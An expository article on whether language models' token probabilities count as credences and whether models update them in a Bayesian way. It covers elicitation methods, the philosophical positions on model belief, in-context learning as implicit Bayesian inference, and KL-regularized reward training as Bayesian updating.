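# Whether language models have credences, and whether they update them as Bayesian priors

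## Probabilities in a language model and what Bayes' rule asks of them

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers often interpret these probabilities as degrees of confidence about the world. On this reading, a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is" is 90% sure that Paris is the capital. Some go further and describe the model as a Bayesian reasoner, which gets prior beliefs from its training and revises them as it reads.

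### From text to probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention is how the model can link "it" to "class". Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, and engineers call the running total the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. Weights are numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from one input to the next.

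The last step gives every token in the vocabulary a score, x, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(token k) = e^(x_k / T) / Σ_i e^(x_i / T)

T is the temperature, which the user picks. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. To produce text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. The probability of a longer answer is the product of each token's probability given everything before it.

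Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and score it at every position by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives zero. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Confident mistakes are penalized so heavily that the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match real frequencies. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first with example conversations and then with human rankings of its replies. It is a form of fine-tuning, the general term for any training that changes the weights after pretraining. After post-training, a token's probability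 partly reflects which replies people liked, so it is no longer simply an estimate of what text comes next.

### Credences and the rule for changing them

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, treat credences as mental states that, together with a person's desires, explain what the person does. They also point out that a language model assigns probabilities to tokens rather than to propositions, a mismatch that causes trouble throughout this subject. For example, "Fincher directed Fight Club" and "Fight Club is a film by Fincher" express the same proposition, but they are different strings of tokens with different probabilities.

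*Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out two norms that Bayesians apply to credences. The first is that credences should obey the axioms of probability. Someone who has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and is willing to bet accordingly, will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false, and so lose $5 either way. The second norm, conditioning, is that someone who learns some evidence should reduce to zero their credence in every possibility the evidence rules out, and scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again.

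Take a curator who thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a certain painting is a forgery. That is the prior. A pigment test comes back positive for 90% of forgeries and, less happily, for 30% of genuine paintings. Those two figures are the likelihoods, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. The test comes back positive. Out of 1,000 paintings like this one, 200 would be forgeries, of which 180 test positive, and 800 would be genuine, of which 240 test positive. The curator can now throw out every painting that would have tested negative. That leaves 420, of which 180 are forgeries, and the posterior, the credence after the evidence, is 180/420, or about 0.43. In symbols, with H for forgery and E for the positive test:

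P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]
= 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

The calculation is quicker with odds, which are a hypothesis's probability divided by the probability of its negation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the prior odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 become posterior odds of 0.75, or a probability of 0.43. A second positive test would multiply the odds by 3 again and raise the curator's credence to 0.69, if its errors are independent of the first test's. If the first test had been negative, it would have divided the prior odds by 7 and left a credence of about 0.03. The two possible posteriors after the first test, weighted by the prior probabilities of a positive result (0.42)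 and a negative one (0.58), average to 0.2, so the curator cannot expect in advance to end up more suspicious.

Bayes' rule specifies how to update a prior, but not which prior to start from. Someone who began at 0.5 should end at 0.75 on the same test. This makes a model's answers harder to grade. If a model reads about the painting and answers 0.75, it may have ignored the prior of 0.2 (the base-rate fallacy), or it may have updated correctly from a prior of 0.5. To tell which, a researcher needs the model's own prior and likelihoods as well as its final answer.

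### Four ways to get a number out of a model

All of this assumes there is a number to start from. Researchers have four main ways to get one from a model, and Keeling and Street illustrate three of them with the question of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

- Token probability: give the model "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and look up the probability of the token "True". If it is 0.75, the supposed credence is 0.75.
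- Repeated sampling: ask "Who directed Fight Club?" a hundred times and count. Ninety-five replies of "David Fincher" suggest a credence of about 0.95, and forty suggest 0.4.
- Stated confidence: ask how confident the model is that Fincher directed the film, and take the reply, say "75%", at its word.
- Activations: run the sentence through the model and apply a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that a researcher has fitted beforehand to statements whose truth is already known.

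The four numbers need not agree, and some of the reasons are mechanical. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model puts 0.75 on "True" and 0.25 on "False". At temperature 0.5 the same scores give 0.9 and 0.1, and at temperature 2 they give about 0.63 and 0.37. Many programs also sample only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. At temperature 1 with a threshold of 0.7, that set contains only "True", so a hundred samples would all be "True" and the model would look certain. Keeling and Street suggest that the natural remedy is to sample at temperature 1 with no cut-off, because those settings match the distribution the model learned. That seems right, but it only makes the sample counts for one-word answers agree with the token probabilities, which have problems of their own.

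One such problem is synonyms. Asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", a model might put 0.50 on "Yes", 0.15 in total on "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", 0.20 on "No" and its equivalents, and the remainder on everything else. The credence is 0.50 if only "Yes" counts, 0.65 if the synonyms count too, and 0.76 if the researcher also divides by the total for all the yes-like and no-like tokens. Keeling and Street object even to the last method, because some of the remainder will be on words like "probably" and "perhaps". Those words also express an attitude to the question, and nobody has a principled way to include a 12% chance of "probably" in a single credence.

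The text before an answer matters even more. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets, held each answer fixed, and measured its token probability (averaged over the answer's tokens) in different contexts. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. This is plausibly because chat models tend to reply to a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a two-word answer an unlikely way to begin, even when it is correct. The context also changed how the answers ranked, since the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757.

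Stated confidence has a different weakness, since it depends on how one asks. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. The rank correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but in more than a quarter of those cases the model passed when given the choice. Passing has the better expected score only when confidence is below two thirds.

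Stated confidence also had almost no correlation (0.086) with the readouts from samples and from activations, which agreed moderately with each other. Some of that agreement is expected, because Ghosh and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether the samples would disagree. The models were also small, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts two accounts of where a stated number comes from. The number may simply reflect the token probabilities that produced the answer, or it may come from a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

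Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared readouts of confidence across 23 open models on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities came closest to the models' actual rate of correct answers, followed by repeated sampling, verbal hedges such as "probably", and stated percentages. On questions with four options, coherent credences must give the favourite answer at least 0.25, but some of the verbal readouts fell below that. Instruction tuning generally made the token and sampling readouts less accurate as probabilities and the verbal ones more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they all measure one quantity. A claim that a model "is 80% confident" therefore has to specify the readout and the prompt before anyone can check it.

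### Updating in the prompt and updating in the weights

New information can reach a model through the prompt or through fine-tuning. Adding the pigment test to the prompt changes the activations that follow and may change the probability of "forgery". The weights stay the same, so a new conversation starts from where this one did. Fine-tuning on documents that report the test changes the weights, so the effect carries over into every later conversation.

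In a limited sense, a model always conditions on its prompt. It defines the probability of a whole text as a product of next-token probabilities, so the probability of a continuation after a prompt is a conditional probability. But the model conditions on the appearance of a string, and only measurement can show whether its answer about the painting goes from 0.2 to 0.43. Fine-tuning does not guarantee even this limited kind of conditioning. A training step on the sentence "the test came back positive" makes that sentence more probable, but no part of the procedure multiplies the odds of forgery by 3.

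Prompting and fine-tuning differ more clearly in practice than in the mathematics. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that running a model with a prompt gives the same output as running it without the prompt on suitably altered weights. But nobody computes those weights, and fine-tuning on the same text would produce different ones. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information by both routes. One dataset described invented celebrities, some always with the name first and others in both orders. The test gave the description of a celebrity whose name had always come first and asked for the name. With the dataset in the prompt, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning, it was nearly always wrong, because it picked names that had appeared as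 completions in training, whatever the question. The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge, and the fine-tuned model then answered some reversed questions correctly.

The celebrity result is awkward for a Bayesian because "A is B" and "B is A" express the same proposition here and should get the same credence. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) addresses the same weakness, that ordinary fine-tuning on a single new fact often fails to change a model coherently. It tries to train models so that one step of fine-tuning has the effect a prompt would have had. We therefore can't assume that conclusions about how models update on information in the prompt also hold for fine-tuning.

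### Two separate questions

Two questions remain. Are a model's probabilities, or the internal states that produce them, credences? And do they change as Bayes' rule requires, either in response to a prompt or through changes to the weights? The questions are related, because it would be strange to call a number a degree of confidence if no evidence ever changed it. Apart from that extreme case, either answer to the first question is compatible with either answer to the second, as the painting example shows.

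The curator who moves from 0.2 to 0.43 has credences and updates them correctly.

A colleague who also starts at 0.2 hears that 90% of forgeries test positive, forgets the prior and moves to 0.75. The colleague has credences too, because conditioning is a norm for how credences should change, and only someone who has credences can violate it.

Suppose a spreadsheet uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a painting is forged. Given a prior of 0.2 and likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.3, it correctly returns 0.43, but it has no opinion about the painting. A language model could likewise predict perfectly what a careful curator would write next without having any internal state that amounts to confidence about forgeries.

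A phone keyboard may give "fake" a probability of 0.2 because its owner has typed that word one time in five, then raise the probability to 0.22 after the word "positive" because of some old messages about a handbag. Neither probability is a credence about the painting, and the odds have not gone up by a factor of 3.

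## Two views on whether a model's probabilities are credences

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have credences, though nobody thinks a phone keyboard that predicts the next word has them. Some hold that a large model plausibly has degrees of confidence about the world, and that its probabilities are at least evidence of them. Others hold that the probabilities are about which text comes next, and that reading them as opinions about paintings or film directors mistakes a fact about language for a fact about the world.

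### The case for credences

Keeling and Street claim that researchers mean it literally when they attribute confidence to models. They also claim that models plausibly have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive, and that current methods may fail to measure those credences even if they exist.

The claim about meaning needs an argument because "the model is 75% confident" could be shorthand. It could state the probability of a token after a string, but then researchers would attribute confidence only in claims like "'Paris' comes next", and they attribute it in claims about many subjects. Or it could mean that engineers can extract a useful number from the model, perhaps to warn users about doubtful answers. Someone who wanted only that would be happy with any calibrated numbers (80% of the claims given 80% are true, for example), wherever they came from. But the people who develop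 these methods often say they want honest models, and some of them worry that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model's own confidence is distinct from the number it outputs. Researchers therefore seem to mean the phrase literally, though they could be wrong that the model has such confidence.

Whether models have credences depends partly on what a credence is. On a behaviourist reading, common in economics, having credences means making choices that fit a pattern. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, an observer can represent that person as maximizing expected utility with some set of credences, whatever is going on inside the person. On a mentalist reading, credences are real internal causes of behaviour. Keeling and Street think the researchers have this reading in mind, since they hope to learn how models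 process information and rarely cite patterns of choice. A model's credences would then be the same kind of state as a person's, but realized in a different material. This assumes functionalism about credences, the view that a state's role in the system makes it the mental state it is.

The argument that language models have credences is an inference to the best explanation. Some models can navigate a simulated environment with text commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout, perhaps because they have internal states that amount to degrees of confidence about it. Keeling and Street think this conclusion is premature, because statistical patterns in writing about space might be enough to explain the ability. They see some further support in the finding that probes can predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a statement is true. But a state that correlates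 with truth could in principle be a desire, if most of what the model wanted happened to be true. And a state that only marks statements as true or false is not a degree of confidence. Keeling and Street set aside models' reports of their own confidence, because a system trained to reproduce human text would produce such reports whether or not it had credences.

Their doubts about measurement go beyond the problems with temperature and synonyms. A stated confidence is only one of many replies the model could have given. Repeated sampling deals with that, but nobody has explained why the frequencies of those replies should reliably reflect a credence. Token probabilities change when "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" becomes "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and there is no principled way to choose the correct wording. So models may have credences while most published claims about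 those credences are false.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident about one part of the case, that language models represent the world. They collect five conditions from philosophical theories of mental representation: internal states should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support recognizable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and arise from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five, with training as the selection process. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe of the model's activations identified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to alter the represented board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

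A model that represents a board has beliefs about it only if the representation also guides its actions, and Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided about whether language models meet this condition. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Coding agents look promising by that standard, because they break a goal into steps, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. But a slightly different prompt can produce very different behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein call potentially the most serious threat to their case. Representationalists, who identify beliefs with internal states that play the right causal role, can more easily attribute beliefs to models, but they face the same problem if those states don't guide behaviour consistently across prompts.

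### Whether a model's states aim at truth

A state can represent the world without being a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, compare believing with imagining. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. A belief is correct only if it is true, and they argue that this standard doesn't apply to any state of a base model. The function of those states is to help predict the training text, and a false picture of the world would serve that function better if it predicted the text better. They conclude that base models are arational, meaning that the norms of rationality don't apply to them at all, just as they don't apply to a toaster. Post-training can change this by rewarding truthful answers, which makes truth part of the states' function. Giving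 the model a camera, or training it on text that developers selected for its truth, might do the same.

For the models that qualify, Hofweber and colleagues define credence as the probability of yes-like replies divided by the total probability of yes-like and no-like replies, the measure that gave 0.76 for *Fight Club*. Keeling and Street objected that this measure ignores replies like "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave those out on purpose because they want to test whether a model's hedges match its credences, and a definition that counted the hedges would partly settle the result in advance. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't address the measure's sensitivity to wording.

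The definition also leaves open whether a model's credences in a claim and in its negation sum to 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat summing to 1 as a norm that a model can violate. A base model has no reason to respect the norm, since its training text is full of contradictions. A model that aims at truth does have a reason, which they take from the philosopher James Joyce. We can score a set of credences by adding up the squared distance of each from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so a lower score is better. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation scores 0.25² + 0.30² = 0.1525 if the claim is true, and 0.75² + 0.70² = 1.0525 if it is false. Credences of 0.725 and 0.275, which sum to 1, score better in both cases, at 0.15125 and 1.05125. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the axioms of probability, some set that obeys the axioms scores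 better whatever the facts are.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the link to truth is weakened because human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Another difficulty is that instruction tuning generally made token probabilities less accurate as probabilities in the comparison by Terranova and colleagues. So token probabilities may be a worse guide to beliefs in the models that, on this account, have the better claim to having them.

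### The case that the probabilities are about text

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that when we give a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of public text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply to that question, as "little star" is to "Twinkle twinkle". The model's task is the same in both cases, though a human reader sees a historical fact in one and a nursery rhyme in the other. Shanahan argues that a model that "knows" that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" doesn't thereby know that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Otherwise, a model that "knows" which word follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would know that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

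This argument is about the bare model. A chatbot is at least the right kind of thing to have beliefs, but Shanahan denies that a simple one does, because belief requires an ability to revise in the light of evidence from the world. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) explains that this was always a claim about when the word "belief" fits without caveats, not about the metaphysics of models. The word fits a person who can walk over to a pot, look inside and report whether it is full. A text-only chatbot can't do that, and systems with cameras, web access or robot bodies come progressively closer. By this standard, the coding agents that Goldstein and Levinstein describe are better candidates for belief than the chatbots of 2022. This supports the claim that whole systems have beliefs, but it does much less to show that a next-token probability inside such a system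 is a credence.

In a related argument, the philosopher Grace Helton holds that nobody can have a belief without being able to change it in response to strong counter-evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn from what they read within a conversation, and that losing that information afterwards doesn't show they lack beliefs, since people forget things too. Hofweber and colleagues are less sure that such changes are responses to evidence. They say it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence when it lacks perception, so they think the norm of conditioning does not yet apply to language models.

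### One false claim, two speakers

Another problem is that the training text was written by many people, who disagree. Shanahan imagines a politician called Boris Frump, whom half the public loves and half hates. After "Boris Frump is a", a base model might give equal probability to a compliment and an obscenity, although hardly anyone is undecided about Frump. Post-training might replace both with "a well-known politician". In Shanahan's view, that still isn't the model's opinion, because the model is now just producing likely words that raters would approve of.

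The same problem affects matters of fact. Take the false claim that the Moon landings were staged, and suppose (the figures are invented) that only two kinds of author write about it. Encyclopedia writers answer "yes" to the question of whether the landings were staged 1% of the time, and posters on a conspiracy forum 90% of the time. A perfect predictor of text weights each kind of author by how likely that author is to have written the page so far:

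P(yes) = P(encyclopedia) × 0.01 + P(forum) × 0.90

If the question appears under an encyclopedia heading, the chance of a forum author might be 0.1%, and the probability of "yes" is about 1%. Under a forum thread heading, the chance of a forum author might be 90%, and the probability of "yes" rises to 81%. With no heading and a 5% chance of a forum author, the probability of "yes" is about 5%.

The facts about the Moon are the same in all these cases. An astronaut who had walked on the Moon and knew the forum well would also give "yes" a probability of 0.81 as the next word there, so the 0.81 isn't evidence of a belief that the landings were staged, and by the same reasoning the 0.01 isn't evidence of a belief that they were real. The 0.05 doesn't describe anyone's confidence. Choosing the encyclopedia figure as the model's true credence because it is nearly correct requires already knowing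 the answer.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two responses for someone who thinks models have credences. First, each session with a model might be a separate agent, so the one on the forum would really be 81% confident. But then the model itself would have no credence about the Moon, and changing a heading would be enough to create a new agent with its own credence. Second, the model might have stable beliefs that its writing departs from, as a liar's words do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, say a belief could belong to the base model, to a single instance of it with its particular context, or to something in between, such as the model in a given persona (a character it can imitate). Post-training makes one persona, the assistant, the usual speaker. A question to the assistant therefore has a more stable answer, but that answer may still be the character's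 rather than the model's.

### Prediction, world models and behaviour

The usual reply to Shanahan is that a system's goal does not determine how the system achieves it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet people track the truth, at least in some areas, as a by-product. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. For example, the best way to predict the date that an almanac prints for the next eclipse is probably to work out when the eclipse will be. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model pretrained to predict the next token does nothing else. The comparison with evolution is also a problem for Hofweber and colleagues. If the goal of training fixes the standard of correctness for a base model's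 states, then reproduction should fix it for ours, and humans would have no beliefs either.

Shanahan had considered a version of this reply. He says a model may well encode knowledge, but so does an encyclopedia, which doesn't believe anything. Othello-GPT is a good answer to this comparison, because the model's moves depended on its representation of the board, while an encyclopedia makes no use of its own contents. It is weaker evidence about credences, because the lists of moves contained no equivalent of the conspiracy forum, so the model never had to predict text that conflicted with the state of the board.

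Another reply is that we have to infer human credences too, from what people say and do. We can test whether someone thinks P more likely than Q by offering them a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for models, which can't collect the dollar and might not care about it if they could. Smolin and Wilder's method doesn't use payment. They gave models 16 differently framed questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including screening patients for kidney disease. They inferred a single number per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. The predictions were good for the most capable models, and Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for such models in these settings.

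This is evidence for credences in roughly the behaviourist sense, but weaker evidence for credences as internal causes. The prompts also varied the task and the stakes but not the speaker, so the single number could belong to the assistant persona. Adding encyclopedia and forum headings would make the test harder by varying the speaker too.

### Four standards for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model, where researchers can read and edit every activation, as they cannot with people. They set out four standards that an internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

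- **Accuracy.** The values that researchers decode from it should be mostly right about claims that the model ought to get right. This means testing on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners".
- **Coherence.** The values should respect logic and probability, and survive rewording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". This too is insufficient, because Herrmann and Levinstein think that what most Westerners believe would also pass.
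- **Uniformity.** One method of decoding should work across subjects, so that researchers can apply it where they don't already know the answer. The reason is mostly practical. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would fail, although Herrmann and Levinstein grant that it would have beliefs in some sense.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation in producing its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should start to recommend something worse, like a newspaper.

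Use is the hardest to test, because nobody can fully explain how a model produces its output. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would behave quite differently.

In the Moon example, evidence of this kind could favour either view. Suppose researchers find a representation that gives "the landings were staged" a value near zero under both headings, even though the probability of "yes" rises from 0.01 under one to 0.81 under the other. Suppose also that raising that value changes the assistant's answers to related questions to match, such as how many people have walked on the Moon. It would then be hard to deny that the model has something like a belief of its own, which it uses to predict speakers who don't share it. To count as a credence, the value would also have to come in degrees, with intermediate values for claims on which the evidence is mixed.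 If instead every such representation changes with the heading, or if editing it changes only the word "yes" after one particular question, the simpler account is that the model represents what a given speaker would say.

Calibration alone favours neither view, since a model that imitated well-calibrated writers would be calibrated too. Probabilities that stay consistent when a question is reworded and that fit the model's decisions are better evidence for credences, especially if this consistency holds when the model writes as a different speaker.

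None of the four standards covers change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs in a model must also respond properly to new information, partly because philosophers agree less about such requirements than about coherence at a single time. But responses to new information could also help distinguish the two views. A credence that the landings were staged should fall if the prompt also includes a report that observatories still bounce lasers off mirrors the astronauts left on the Moon. It should stay roughly the same if the forum heading is added instead, however much the probability of "yes" goes up.

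## Two views on whether a pretrained model acts as a Bayesian prior

A language model's probabilities change as it reads, whether or not they are credences, and there is a mathematical argument that the best changes follow Bayes' rule. Many researchers conclude that a pretrained model acts as a prior over the hidden sources of text, and that a prompt updates this prior. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) call this the latent posterior model in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*. Sceptics answer that the argument describes an ideal predictor, while actual models learn rules of thumb that imitate one in familiar cases. They add that training a model's weights is not Bayesian conditioning.

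### A prompt as evidence about who wrote it

In the earlier example, encyclopedia writers answer "yes" 1% of the time when asked whether the Moon landings were staged, and forum posters answer "yes" 90% of the time. Suppose the training text has 1,000 pages, 950 by encyclopedia writers and 50 by forum posters, and on each page the author answers this question and then a second one, whether the photographs were faked. The rates are the same for both questions, and an author's second answer doesn't depend on the first.

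In 1,000 pages, an average of 9.5 encyclopedia pages and 45 forum pages start with a "yes", so the best probability for a first "yes" is 54.5/1,000, or 0.0545. About 40.6 of those 54.5 pages, nearly all from the forum, also have a second "yes", so the frequency of another "yes" after the first is 40.6/54.5, or 0.745.

Matching the frequencies minimizes log loss, so training pushes the model to raise its probability that the next answer is "yes" from 0.0545 to 0.745 after a single "yes". If it stayed at 0.0545, its average loss on the second answer of pages that start with a "yes" would be 2.18 instead of 0.57. Bayes' rule also gives 0.745. The prior that the author is a forum poster is 0.05, the first "yes" raises it to 45/54.5 = 0.826, and the probability of a second "yes" is 0.826 × 0.90 + 0.174 × 0.01 = 0.745. The training data doesn't have to label the two kinds of author, and a table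 of counts would give the same answer.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out the general argument, which Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, had made earlier. Let s be a hidden source (a kind of author, say, not a fact about the Moon), P(s) its share of the training text, and x the text so far. Then the true probability of the next token is

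P(next given x) = Σ_s P(next given x and s) × P(s given x)

where P(s given x) is proportional to P(s) × P(x given s), as in Bayes' rule. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive distribution. Any other predictor has a higher expected log loss. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how far apart they are, which is zero only if they are identical.

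*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out that, even with the right loss function, a model follows the formula only if some setting of its weights produces the posterior predictive and training finds that setting. Small models can come close to meeting both conditions. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on sequences of coin flips, drawing the coin's bias for each sequence uniformly between 0 and 1. To find the model's implied beliefs about a coin, they let it continue a sequence for a long time, recorded the proportion of ones, and repeated this many times. With no prompt, the proportions were spread almost evenly, like the prior. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, they clustered around 0.18, with close to the spread that Bayes'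 rule requires.

### Learning a task from examples

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied the idea to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". Nobody trained it to learn from such lists, which are unlike most documents. Xie and colleagues propose that a model has to infer what kind of document it has been given to predict the rest. Short biographies usually give a name and then a nationality, so the examples are evidence for that pattern, which the researchers call a concept.

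They proved a version of this for an artificial language. Each training document has one hidden concept, which sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. A prompt strings together independent examples from one concept, with separators between them. Such a prompt is improbable as a document. A biography, for example, goes from a person's nationality to their occupation, not to another person's name. Each example therefore gives some information about the concept, but the join between examples adds some that is misleading.

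With n examples, the prompt multiplies the odds of a wrong concept against the right one by e^(nr), where r is the average log likelihood ratio per example. If r is −0.5, twenty examples multiply the odds by about 0.00005. The theorem assumes that the information in each example outweighs the error from the joins, which makes r negative for every wrong concept. Longer examples help because each still has only one join. As the number of examples grows without limit, the model's top answer becomes the right one, with the lowest error rate any predictor could achieve.

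The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept was in the training data. It also assumes that the separator doesn't strongly favour a wrong concept, that examples start roughly as text after a separator normally would, and that the right concept doesn't make any part of the prompt impossible. Even then, the theorem concerns only which answer is most probable, so a model could satisfy it and still give that answer a probability of 0.6 where the Bayesian figure was 0.95.

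Xie and colleagues also trained networks on about 10 million tokens of such text, from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Examples didn't help a model that had seen only one concept in training, or one trained on random transitions, and models failed on concepts that were not in the training data. These results fit the theory well, but two others fit it less clearly. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%, and models with nearly equal loss on ordinary documents differed a lot in accuracy on prompts. A transformer with 12 layers got 81% right and one with 16 layers got 85%, both with a loss of 1.33, while an older type of network with a loss of 1.35 got 96%. Low loss on documents apparently doesn't guarantee good inference from prompts that don't resemble documents.

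### Predictors that behave as if they had a prior

De Finetti's theorem leads to a similar conclusion without any assumption about how the training data arose. A program that contains no hypotheses about a coin can still predict its flips by a fixed rule. After k ones in n flips, it might give a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next flip is a one. It would then give the sequence 1, 1, 0 a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the sequence 0, 1, 1 a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/12. Predictors like this are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the observations doesn't affect the probability of the whole sequence.

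De Finetti proved that if a predictor is exchangeable for sequences of every length, its probabilities are exactly those of someone who has a prior over the coin's bias and conditions on each flip. For this program, the prior is uniform. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) concludes that next-token probabilities are enough to define a Bayesian model. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that a weaker condition, the martingale property, is enough to give something like a posterior. Under this condition, a model's predictions don't drift on average as it reads its own samples. For a behaviourist about credences, predicting in this way may be all there is to having a prior. A mentalist would still want to know whether anything inside the program corresponds to the prior, and only its two counts do.

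Text is not exchangeable, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differ in both probability and meaning. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues accept this in *Deep de Finetti* (2023) but argue that a document's topic depends little on word order, so the theorem might hold approximately for topics. They trained a small transformer on artificial documents, each an unordered mixture of words from five topics. In the easiest condition, a linear probe of its activations identified a document's main topic 83% of the time, compared with 87% for the type of statistical topic model used to generate the documents. Probes also recovered topics from models trained on natural text, where the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

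### Reward training as an update

The Bayesian view also has a version for post-training. Developers often train a model to produce text that gets a high reward, usually a score from a second model that predicts human ratings. If reward were all that counted, the best model would produce only the highest-scoring text, over and over. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If p0(y) is the probability that the pretrained model gives to a text y, r(y) is the reward and b is the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximize

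average reward − b × KL(p, p0)

The probabilities that maximize this are

p*(y) = p0(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z makes them sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a short proof. The objective is equal to b ln Z − b × KL(p, p*), and the first term doesn't depend on p, so the best choice is to make the divergence zero by setting p to p*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read p0 as a prior, exp(r/b) as the evidence and p* as the posterior.

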